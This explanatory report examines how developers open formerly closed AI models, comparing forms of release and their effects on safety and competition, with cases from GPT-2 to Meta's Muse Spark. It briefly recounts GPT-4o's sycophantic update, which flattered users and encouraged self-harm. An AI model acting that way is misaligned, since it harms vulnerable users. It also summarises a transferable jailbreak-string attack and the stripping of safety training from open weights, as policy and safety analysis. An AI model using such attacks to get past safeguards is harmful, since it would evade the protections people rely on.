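# Opening Formerly Closed AI Models: Forms of Release and Their Consequences for Safety and Competition

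## What does it mean to open a closed AI model?

Many of the strongest AI models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model on its own servers and people use it only through an app or an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to those servers. An opened model, as the term is used here, is a formerly closed model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and change it. xAI and Baidu have opened models in this way, and Meta did so in October 2026 with a version of Muse Spark.

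Publishing a model's weights moves control over it from the developer to whoever holds a copy. This affects safety, because many protections run on the developer's servers, and competition, because other firms can sell the same model. The size of these effects depends on what the developer publishes, and developers use "open" to mean quite different things.

### Using a model and holding a copy

Scientific American, in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes training as adjusting billions or trillions of numerical dials until the system can predict text. The settings of those dials are the weights, and they hold most of what the model has learned. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that OpenAI published for download. The larger one has 116.8 billion parameters, stored in a file of 60.8 gibibytes (about 65 gigabytes), which is small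 enough to fit on a single high-end graphics processor. Producing the weights is expensive, since training this model took 2.1 million hours of processor time, but copying them costs almost nothing.

Open models can still be expensive to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as the larger gpt-oss model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that serving the largest models and fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller set of data) takes substantial computing power and expertise. The smaller gpt-oss model works on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, but only well-equipped organisations and those who rent from them can run the largest models.

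*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may include steps before and after the model, or more than one model. The paper defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on), a description of the architecture and enough code to run it. Anyone with these can see the full set of probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, while the user of a chat service sees only the words chosen.

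Unlike a user of a service, someone with a copy of the model can also keep sensitive data on the premises, work without an internet connection, or adapt the model to a language that the developer neglected. Tse and colleagues add that some research on the inner workings of models needs direct access to the parameters, which an API alone does not give.

### What a developer can publish

Weights are only one product of a long process. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, list 17 components that a developer could release and sort them into three classes, from the minimal Class III to the complete Class I. A release qualifies for a class only if it includes every required component under an open licence. The main components are these:

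| Component | What an outsider can do with it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights and architecture | Run the model, fine-tune it, pass on changed copies | III |
| Documentation: technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Learn the intended uses, the test results and the general make-up of the data | III |
| Inference code | Run the model as the developer ran it and repeat its benchmark results | II |
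| Training code | See how the developer trained the model, and train again on other data | II |
| Training data and the code that prepared it | Look for bias or unwanted material, rebuild the model from a different mixture | I |
| Intermediate checkpoints (the weights as saved at stages of training) | Follow how the model gained or lost knowledge along the way | I |

White and colleagues hold that Class III already contains what people need to study, modify and build upon a model. That seems right for fine-tuning, but deeper changes seem to require more. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on fully open search agents, lists experiments that are impossible or very hard with the weights alone: rebuilding the model from a different mixture of data, changing the objective of its first and largest round of training, and trying another architecture. An organisation that only fine-tunes other people's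 models may be unable to make further progress if the developer closes its next model or changes the terms, because it keeps its existing copy but cannot continue the work that produced it.

Research best shows the value of the rarer components. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) cites a study in which researchers inserted new information into the training data of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, and then watched the model memorise or forget it. They could do this only because Ai2 had published the data and the checkpoints as well as the final weights.

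### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer keeps back. "Open source" is a stricter term, though companies and journalists often use it for the same releases. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate one for AI. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply three things:

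- the parameters, under terms that the OSI approves;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, under an approved licence;
- "data information", an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The same conditions apply to the term "open-source weights". Intermediate checkpoints are optional; the Open Source Initiative calls them "nice to have" in a comparison.

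The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require developers to release all their training data. Its FAQ divides the data into four classes. Developers must release any data they may legally reshare. For public data and data on sale, they must say where to get them. For data that nobody may pass on, such as medical records, a detailed description is enough. A hospital, for instance, could use the description to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

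The security writer Bruce Schneier criticises this last allowance in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*. He argues that training data is the source code of a neural network, because the data programs it, and that a definition which permits secret data makes no sense. The OSI replies that the comparison with source code fails, and that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to the niche where every text is free to share. Both have a point, because they have different users in mind. A description of the data may well be enough for someone who wants to build a similar system, but it is a poor substitute for the data itself when someone suspects that the model contains a particular document or a planted behaviour and wants to check.

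For most well-known releases the dispute hardly matters, because they fail even the weaker standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the data recipe that the OSI's definition requires. Mozilla prints this result beside the ten points of the OSI's older definition for software, which do not mention training data, so the result is best read as a finding about data alone. Some models do appear to qualify. Mozilla's introduction describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code. When volunteers tested the OSI's definition on existing systems, Olmo and four others passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and xAI's Grok did not.

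A permissive licence does not make a model fully open either. The Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report carry an OSI-approved licence, but warns that this does not make them open-source AI. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, are released under Apache 2.0, an OSI-approved licence, but their model card describes the training data in only a few sentences.

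### What the developer gives up

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind much of ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had no way to take back and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can delete its own copy of the file, which makes the model harder to find, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people can still get it from anyone who stored or re-hosted it.

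Updates become voluntary for the same reason. When the host of a closed model corrects a fault, every user gets the correction. The publisher of an open-weight model can only release a better version, and the fault remains in every product that still uses the old one.

The developer also can no longer monitor how the model is used, so it cannot watch for patterns of abuse or trace harm to an account. Tse and colleagues concede that even an API provider has a narrow view of what its customers finally do with the answers, but that view is still much better than none, and the provider needs it to decide whom to bar. A host can check who its customers are, limit how much they send, and suspend them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that once someone else holds a copy of the model, the developer loses each of these controls "with respect to that copy". The holder can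 remove the safety training, build the model into an agent with access to tools, and redistribute the result, all without the developer's knowledge.

A developer that opens a model usually continues to host it, and it keeps every power it had over its own service. But it can no longer be sure that a user it turns away has nowhere else to get the same model.

The developer also gives up control over price. Any firm with enough processors can host an open-weight model and charge what it likes, and a customer with its own hardware pays the developer nothing, unless the licence says otherwise. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025, found that list prices varied much less between hosts than did speed, the length of text accepted and the handling of errors. The developer therefore loses control over quality too, and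 a customer disappointed by a slow or badly configured host may blame the model.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list of five distinctive properties of open-weight models that Kapoor and colleagues drew up in 2024. Users gain broader access, easier customisation and the ability to run and adapt a model locally. The developer loses the ability to rescind access and to monitor use. Better engineering could not remove these losses, because they follow from what users gain. Tse and colleagues observe that a closed model can become open later, but an open-weight model cannot become closed again. A developer that delays releasing the weights can therefore still choose either option.

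### Three acts that share a name

People speak of a company "opening its model" when it has done any of three things, and the consequences differ.

A developer may publish the deployed checkpoint, which is the set of weights its service has been using to respond to customers. Outsiders' findings about the model from using the service then also apply to the published copy, except where they depend on the filters and other systems around the model. Every customer can also download the exact model it had been using through the service.

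A developer may instead keep the original weights private and publish a version retrained for release, for example one with stronger refusals or with some dangerous knowledge removed. Further training can change a model in unintended ways, so test results and experience with the original apply only in part to the released version, and a shared name is weak evidence that the two behave alike. Outsiders can compare them only by their answers.

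A company may instead publish a smaller or separate model while keeping the original closed. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with its two gpt-oss models, neither of which was ever the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trained them with techniques similar to those it had used for o3, one of its closed reasoning models. The larger came close to o4-mini, another closed reasoning model, on several benchmarks. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reports analyst Dylan Patel's view that OpenAI deliberately used only publicly known components so it could release something useful without revealing the methods behind its best systems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release complementary to the company's other products. Meta also released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, in August 2026 while Muse Spark was still closed.

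A developer gives up far less by releasing a separate open model than by opening a closed one. OpenAI gave up the ability to recall gpt-oss, oversee its use and control its price, but kept all three for the models that earned its money. If the release did not hurt OpenAI's business, that is poor evidence that a company could open its main product and do as well. It is also poor evidence that opening a closed model would be as safe, because OpenAI knew from the start that gpt-oss would leave its servers. It filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data, and before release it fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model for harmful purposes to find out how far an attacker could get.

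### What is particular to a model that was closed first

When a model has spent time behind an API, its developer has seen what people ask of it, where it fails and how they try to misuse it. For example, GPT-4o's flattery problem appeared only after release, when OpenAI could still undo it. If OpenAI had published those weights on the first day, the flattering version would still be in circulation.

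The value of the record of a model's hosted use depends on its length and what it covers. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which leaves ten days of hosted use to learn from. Even a long record comes from people who knew the developer might be watching and whose requests may have passed through filters, so it shows little about what someone would do with a private copy they could retrain. A clean record is therefore decent evidence about ordinary faults but much weaker evidence about deliberate abuse.

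The developer also planned the model's safety on the assumption that it would control the server. Casper and colleagues report that the leading closed developers combine training with content filters and the enforcement of usage policies. Some of those protections are not included when the weights are released. OpenAI warned users of gpt-oss that they might have to add safeguards to match the protections built into its API, which is why it published a "model card" and not a "system card". The gap may be wider for a formerly closed model, since its developer did not have to consider during training whether the weights would be safe on their own. The gap is also hard to close afterwards. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it, so a developer that did not filter the training data at the outset has missed the easiest time to keep that knowledge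 out.

Finally, an opened model already has paying customers. Its developer gives up an exclusive position in selling access, which the developer of a model that was open from the start never had. Customers can then move to another host, or to their own machines, without changing models. Moonshot had reasons to accept this. Three days after announcing K3, it had to stop taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights would let the company draw on computing power that others had already built while it continued to sell access itself. A developer with spare processors and customers tied to its service would have much less to gain from opening its model.

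## Which forms of release can a developer choose from?

A developer that wants outsiders to use its model has many options between a chat service and a free download. The usual starting point for describing them is the six-level scale from closed to open in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which is based on releases from 2018 to 2022. Outsiders can study and audit a more open system more easily, but the developer has less power to limit harm.

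### Solaiman's six levels

People outside the company cannot use a fully closed system and may not even know it exists. The developer pays for all the computing and has nothing to withdraw. Solaiman's examples are Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. The public sees only what the company chooses to show. If the company shows only pictures of animals and human silhouettes, outsiders can learn little about how the system depicts people.

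In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and uses the time between them to look for misuse and study possible harms. At each step, it can admit more users to a hosted model or publish a larger version, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. As long as the model is only hosted, the developer sees the requests, pays for the computing and can go back a step. Once it has published weights, it can only decline to take the next step. Solaiman finds no standard interval between steps, and notes that substantial research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. A developer may not have that long if the weights leak. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

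With hosted access, people use the model through an app or a web page. They can do little more than send requests and read the answers, which limits what outside researchers can study. The developer sees every request and can change the model or close an account at any time. It also pays for the computing, and may recover that cost through subscriptions.

Through an API, outsiders can build products on the model and test it with thousands of automated requests. Some developers also let them fine-tune it. The developer runs the machines and can log requests, limit their number and cut off a customer. Customers usually pay by the amount of text. Outsiders can also use an API to learn things the developer doesn't disclose. For example, people used testing software from the research collective EleutherAI to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API.

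A downloadable system comes with its weights but lacks some other parts, such as the training data. Outsiders can study and change it on their own machines, where the developer can't see or control what they do, but they must pay for the computing themselves. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release* that Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end graphics processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. They list a price of $16 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) for output from a hosted copy. At that price, $200,000 would buy 12.5 billion tokens of output, so only heavy users are likely to save money by buying the hardware.

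In a fully open release, the developer publishes every part of the model, including the training data and code. Outsiders can then study how the model was made and, if they can pay for the training, rebuild it. The developer has no more control over use than if it had published only the weights, and it also reveals its methods. Most of Solaiman's examples come from organisations founded on openness, such as the BigScience community, where over 1,000 researchers worked on the language model BLOOM.

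The scale has two limitations that matter for opened models. First, Solaiman placed each system according to its status when its developer announced it, so GPT-2 counts as a staged release although anyone can now download it. An opened model likewise changes position when its weights are released. Second, the scale mixes different kinds of choices, since staging is a timetable, while hosting and downloading are ways of delivering a model. Solaiman treats gating, or limiting access to approved people, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with an app, an API or a download.

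### Forms that do not fit on the scale

Two APIs at the same level of the scale can differ greatly in safety if one developer checks its customers and the other does not. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the stricter arrangement its name. Under structured access, outsiders use a model through an interface whose controls prevent harmful uses and stop users from escaping the controls by altering the model or building their own version. The idea is that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so a developer that keeps the file on its own servers can let outsiders use the model without giving them the weights.

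Some of the controls can be rules instead of software. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or refuse customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis. With GPT-3, OpenAI treated uses such as extracting keywords as generally safe, banned uses such as spam, and judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. A developer can easily change these rules when it learns that they are too strict or too lenient.

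Shevlane doubts that a developer can get the same effect by publishing a model with a piece missing. Microsoft researchers tried this with the chatbot DialoGPT. Because its output was often offensive, they left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. This blocked good and bad uses alike, and users who found replacement code online could use the model without restriction.

Developers release gated weights only to applicants they have approved who accept their terms. Many such releases are limited to researchers, but a developer can also give researchers access without letting them download the model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) favours the idea of a "research API", which gives trusted researchers and auditors more freedom to fine-tune a model than ordinary customers have. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could also send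 an analysis program to the developer, which would run it on the model and return the results. The developer can later end either of these kinds of access, whereas a recipient of gated weights still has the file even if the developer ends the agreement.

A developer can also choose delayed release, promising to release the weights on a set date or once a newer model has replaced the current one. Unlike staged release, this doesn't depend on a review of what happened at the previous step. Solaiman and colleagues think that a set time frame can help people understand the threats and trust the process. Seger and colleagues also leave room for delay, arguing that some models will be too risky to open "at least initially". A developer that breaks such a promise may damage its reputation.

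Finally, a developer can publish a smaller substitute and keep the main model closed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Shevlane considers size a very imprecise control, since the small versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, not only at writing fake news. Weaker performance hardly matters for some purposes, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recommends small open models for education on the grounds that students do not need the strongest system available. Small models are much less useful to researchers who study abilities that appear only in the largest models. Seger and colleagues report that small models do not reliably show those abilities, even after fine-tuning on a large model's outputs.

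A substitute may also expose the model it is meant to protect. Seger and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers used the weights of open models to compute strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests. The same strings also worked on GPT-4 and other closed models. A small open model related to a hosted one could give attackers a convenient way to search for such strings.

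### The LLaMA leak as a test of gating

In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. The weights leaked a week later and have been publicly available online since. Seger and colleagues, who describe the episode, expect such leaks to be frequent because a model's weights usually fit in less than 256 gigabytes and people can share them without leaving a trace.

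Approving each applicant gives limited protection because the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose that each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking a copy of the weights, whether on purpose or by carelessness. The chance of at least one leak is about 2 per cent with 20 recipients and about 63 per cent with 1,000, even if each recipient is just as trustworthy. A developer that wants to serve a whole research community needs many recipients and therefore faces the higher risk.

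Seger and colleagues still see a use for gated weights, with precautions. They would give the weights only to people whose work requires them, check each recipient's plans, past activities and funding, and put a unique fingerprint in each copy where feasible. A fingerprint could identify the source of a leak and so discourage carelessness, but it cannot retrieve the leaked copy. Solaiman similarly calls the gating of downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism" but still considers it a real barrier. Researchers share files and passwords within their circles, and the developer cannot monitor them all.

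One leak does not show how often gating fails, since successful gating attracts little attention. But a developer whose gated weights leak ends up with an open-weight model that it never prepared for the public, so it would be prudent to assess gated weights as though everyone will eventually have them.

### One model in every form

A hypothetical company hosts a chat model called Heron, about the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The table applies each form of release to Heron and shows whether the company could undo it.

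| Form | What outsiders can do | What the company can still see and withdraw | Who pays for computing | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read what the company says about Heron | Everything | The company | Yes |
| Hosted app | Send requests and read answers | Sees requests; can close accounts or withdraw Heron | The company, perhaps from subscriptions | Yes |
| API | Build products, run bulk tests, perhaps fine-tune | As with the app; can also cap each customer's volume | The company runs the machines; customers pay for use | Yes, except for answers that customers have kept |
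| Structured access | Use Heron for permitted purposes | Sees who uses Heron and for what; can change the rules | As with the API | Yes, with the same exception |
| Research API | Fine-tune Heron or examine its workings, if approved | Sees the experiments; can end the access | The company, or researchers through fees or grants | Yes, except for findings |
| Staged release of the hosted model | Join when the company admits their group | Sees each group's use; can stop or go back | The company | Yes |
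| Smaller substitute | Run and change a small model, "Heron Mini" | Full control of Heron, none of Mini | The company for Heron, holders for Mini | Yes for Heron, no for Mini |
| Delayed release | Use the hosted Heron until the date, then download it | Everything until the date | The company, then holders | Only until the date |
| Gated weights | Run and change Heron, if approved | Knows the recipients; can end agreements but not retrieve files | Recipients | No |
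| Downloadable by anyone | Run, change and pass on Heron | Nothing beyond its own service | Holders, or hosts that charge them | No |
| Fully open | Also rebuild Heron from its data and code | Nothing beyond its own service | Holders | No |

The company can move among the hosted forms in any order and learn something each time. Seger and colleagues say this experience should inform any later decision to release the weights. If the company had to add many safeguards between stages to prevent harm, that is a strong sign that publishing the weights would lead to misuse, because people could then get around those safeguards. But competitors may win customers while the company waits, and people who would benefit from the model get it later.

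Even hosted release can have effects that last after access ends. Customers can train another model on the answers they have collected, which is known as distillation. Shevlane suggests limiting the number of requests per user as one defence. Closing an API also breaks the products that other companies have built on it, so hosted release may be hard to reverse in practice, even though it is technically reversible.

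### Frameworks that look at each part

Two downloadable models can differ widely in what their developers publish besides the weights. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, therefore describe openness part by part. Their framework came out of the Columbia Convening, a project that brought together over 40 researchers and practitioners at the invitation of Mozilla and Columbia University. It has three layers:

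- infrastructure, such as chips and software libraries;
- the model, made up of datasets, code and weights;
- the product, which includes the user interface, the standing instructions that the model receives, and the usage records.

The framework then covers the documentation, safeguards and licence for each part. It is descriptive, with no score and no minimum for calling a system open. Basdevant and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system, because a model alone lacks the context to recognise misuse. The framework is helpful for thinking about opened models because it puts the filters and standing instructions, which do not come with the weights, in the product layer.

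Other frameworks score models. Basdevant and colleagues mention a Radboud University project that rates ChatGPT-like models on 13 criteria, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has 100 indicators. A total score makes comparison easy, but two models can get the same total with different parts missing, and points for good documentation don't help a researcher who needs the training data. More fundamentally, EleutherAI has objected that scores encourage people to treat transparency as a goal in itself, when its purpose is to serve other values, such as accountability.

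The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into the three classes described in the previous section instead of adding up a total. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recommends the framework as the reference standard for judging the openness of AI systems that seek recognition as digital public goods, which are open resources that further the UN's development goals. In the foreword, Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, notes that no AI system has yet gained that status and warns that an open licence does not make a system usable by people who lack the data, computers and expertise to run it.

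Solaiman and colleagues build their framework around this gap between what a developer has published and what people can use. The framework has three axes. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run or adapt a system. Technical usability covers the interfaces, documentation and skills people need to work with it. Utility covers how useful the system is to them, including which languages it handles and how much text it accepts.

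They apply the axes to two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, and two closed ones, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as of early 2025. The processors needed to run DeepSeek v3 cost about $256,000, whereas users of the closed models needed no special hardware. But people could also use DeepSeek v3 through its developer's API for $1.10 per million output tokens, compared with $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $30 for GPT-4. The four models were largely comparable in utility, though only the closed ones accepted images. For customers without the hardware to run a model themselves, then, the open and closed models differed in practice mostly in price and choice of host.

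The form of release only partly determines the risk, because how easily people can use the model also matters. A simple interface helps a nurse or a teacher who cannot program, but it helps an unskilled criminal just as much. A huge open-weight model that few people can run may reach fewer wrongdoers than a closed one with a free app, although nobody can monitor those who do run it.

The MAIAM proposal goes further and sorts access into three tiers by purpose: learning, exploration (research and development) and frontier work. A system goes into the strictest tier indicated by any one of its capability, autonomy, field of use or intended purpose. A moderately capable agent that acts unsupervised for long periods could therefore be placed in the frontier tier, where nobody may download the weights. Independent bodies would set the tiers rather than the developer. The scheme depends on those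 bodies agreeing on thresholds, and the proposal does not test whether they could.

### Can other forms achieve what open release is for?

Seger and colleagues argue that developers should not open some highly capable models, at least at first, partly because less risky forms of release can serve many of the same aims. They do not claim that models were already too dangerous to open in 2023, and they concede that the alternatives do not replace all the benefits of opening a model. The alternatives serve some aims better than others.

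Outside researchers who measure what a model can do usually need only its answers, which an API supplies. Work on making models follow people's intentions typically requires fine-tuning, which an API can also allow. Research on a model's internal workings does need the weights, but Seger and colleagues thought that closed weights did little to hold it back, because its methods could not yet cope with the largest models. They were judging the methods of 2023, and their argument weakens as those methods improve. A stronger argument for their view is that researchers outside the big companies sometimes lack the computers to run a large model at all. A research API that includes the computing may be more useful to them than weights they cannot run.

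Researchers who use an interface may also lack facts that their study depends on. Seger and colleagues cite researchers who gave up a comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, because they could not find out whether the two had the same base model. A developer that decides what researchers may do also influences what they find. Seger and colleagues would give those decisions to a body that represents several interests, since a company has reason to favour researchers who suit its business.

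Auditors can test a model without downloading it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center tested it for dangerous abilities, largely by sending it prompts. Auditors who need to fine-tune a model can use a research API or gated weights. Opening testing to everyone has so far added less than giving auditors access. When OpenAI offered $20,000 in API credits for reports of problems with ChatGPT, it received over 1,500 submissions, but few described problems its own testers had not already found.

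Under these arrangements, the developer chooses the auditor and may choose a lenient one, so Seger and colleagues want governments to consider compulsory audits. Publishing the weights removes this problem because anyone can then test the model and report the results. But by then the developer can no longer withdraw the model, whereas an audit of a hosted model can still stop a release. An independent audit before opening a closed model is therefore more useful to the developer than public scrutiny afterwards, though it can have both.

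Customisation is harder to replace, and Seger and colleagues accept that open release benefits new applications more than other kinds of progress. As substitutes, they propose plug-ins reviewed before publication, fine-tuning through an API, and gated access to weights for identified companies. These would be enough for many businesses. But a host may restrict the data customers train on, the amount of training, or access to the resulting weights, sometimes to protect its own business. Solaiman and colleagues add that a hosted model can change without notice, while a local copy stays the same. A firm that needs a fixed version, or cannot send its data to anyone else, has no full substitute for holding the weights.

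The most contested aim is to spread control over AI beyond a few companies. Seger and colleagues distinguish four things people may want when they speak of democratising AI: to help develop it, to use it, to share in the profits, and to have a say in how it is governed. They find that open release helps development most and governance least. Even in development, outsiders without large budgets can adapt a model but cannot build the next one. People can sometimes benefit from a system without being able to use it themselves. For example, a laboratory could withhold a drug-discovery system because it could also design poisons, but still make the medicines available to everyone.

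Shevlane also argues that publishing weights lets each user do as they like with the model but gives nobody a say over what other users do. Wide availability does not necessarily help the less powerful either. If everyone could buy handcuffs, the police would still be the ones with the authority to make arrests, and an employer gets more out of surveillance software than an employee does.

Seger and colleagues suggest giving the public a real say through citizens' assemblies, oversight boards whose members the public helps to choose, and regulation by democratic governments. These could influence a developer's decisions in ways that downloading a model cannot. But a company can ignore an assembly that has no legal force, and a government may decline to regulate. People who have the weights can continue their work whatever the company or the government decides. Structured access cannot give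 users that independence, because its safety benefit comes from the developer's power to withdraw the model.

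## How have developers opened models they had kept closed?

Developers have published the weights of closed models after keeping them closed for between eleven days and about a year. Some used the time to study the model, some waited until they had a better one, and some had set the date for releasing the weights before the model launched. Meta's Muse Spark is the most important case to examine because Meta published a long safety assessment of the closed version about six months before it released an open version.

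### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published the two middle versions in May and August and the largest on 5 November. GPT-2 is the best-known case of a developer that withheld weights, looked for evidence of harm and then released them, although it is not quite an opened model in the sense used here, because OpenAI never offered the public a hosted version of the largest model.

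During those months OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers. Researchers at Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found news text written by GPT-2. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and OpenAI treated this small difference as a reason to release the largest. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on without other checks.

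OpenAI also said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is weak evidence of safety, because people who had downloaded the smaller versions could misuse them without OpenAI noticing. By November, OpenAI was also no longer the only possible source of such a model, since two graduate students at Brown University had published their own reproduction of the largest version in August. Waiting gave OpenAI evidence that it could not have had in February, but other people's work also made it easier to justify releasing the largest version.

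### Grok, AlphaFold 3 and ERNIE

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its chatbot Grok to a first group of users in early November 2023. On 11 March 2024, shortly after he had sued OpenAI for abandoning its original mission, Musk promised to open Grok that same week. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 on 17 March, about four and a half months after the closed launch, along with code to run the model. It had 314 billion parameters and came under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

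xAI released Grok's weights from the end of its first and largest round of training, before the further training that turned the model into the chatbot people had been using. Anyone who wanted an assistant had to do the remaining training themselves.

Google DeepMind opened AlphaFold 3 because scientists complained. The model, which DeepMind developed with its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the structure of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules. When the paper appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, researchers could use the model only through a free website that limited daily requests and barred commercial use. Hundreds of scientists objected that they could not check or build on the work without the code. Within days DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it did so on 11 November.

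Anyone can download AlphaFold 3's code, but DeepMind gives the weights only to academic researchers who apply and accept non-commercial terms. This addresses the scientists' complaint without giving drug companies a free alternative to working with Isomorphic.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, gave a commercial reason for opening its ERNIE 4.5 model. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long defended closed models. In February 2025, after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's open-weight models, he argued that opening a good model makes people curious to try it, which helps it spread. That month, Baidu announced that it would open ERNIE 4.5, its next model, on 30 June. It launched the closed version on 16 March and, on 30 June as planned, published ten models of different sizes under Apache 2.0, the largest with 424 billion parameters.

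xAI's second release followed a rule that Musk had described in February 2025, when xAI launched Grok 3. The company would open each model once its successor was fully available, and he expected this to happen for Grok 2 within a few months. xAI published the weights on 23 August 2025, about a year after Grok 2's closed launch and six months after Musk's statement. Musk called the released model Grok 2.5 and described it as xAI's best model of the previous year. The licence was xAI's own and more restrictive than the one for Grok-1.

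In the same announcement, Musk promised to open Grok 3 in about six months. In February 2026, when that time was up, he confirmed that the release was still to come. xAI is not known to have published the weights since then. Musk's rule has therefore been a poor guide to timing. Customers can infer from it which model xAI intends to open next, but xAI decides for itself when a model is "fully available".

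### Intervals planned in advance

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 about eleven days after the hosted launch in July 2026, close to the date it had announced. The French developer Mistral followed a similar plan with Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. It offered a preview on 6 October 2026 and said it would release the weights on 27 October.

Unlike developers who open a model they had meant to keep closed, Moonshot and Mistral knew before launch that outsiders would hold the weights, so they could prepare the model for that from the start. A preview of a few days or weeks is too short for outside research like that which OpenAI arranged for GPT-2. Its main use is probably to let the developer sell access first and to give other hosts time to prepare.

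### Muse Spark as a closed model

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years before it launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as the first product of a complete overhaul of the company's AI work. People could use it on Meta's website and in its app, while selected customers had a private preview of an API, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points on its index of general ability, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released a year earlier. Because Muse Spark was close to the best rival models, Meta had more to lose by releasing its weights.

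Meta still planned to release open models. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* describes a plan to keep new models closed at first, to manage safety risks and protect their specifications, and to offer open versions later. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on the day Muse Spark launched that the Muse family would include new open-source models. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, spoke of plans to open-source future versions. Neither man gave a date or promised to release the weights of Muse Spark itself.

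Meta published its safety assessment shortly after the launch. On 20 April, Williams (2026) wrote in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* that Meta had published a 158-page report the week before. A copy of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, so Meta may have revised the report after publishing it. In the report, Meta applies its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which sets rules for handling catastrophic risks from its most capable models.

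The framework has three risk levels. A model is "high risk" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of several routes to catastrophe, such as a small group with modest skills succeeding at the complex laboratory work needed to make a chemical or biological weapon. Meta may release such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The top level, "critical", covers models that could be dangerous even during development, or whose release would make possible a catastrophe that no safeguard could prevent.

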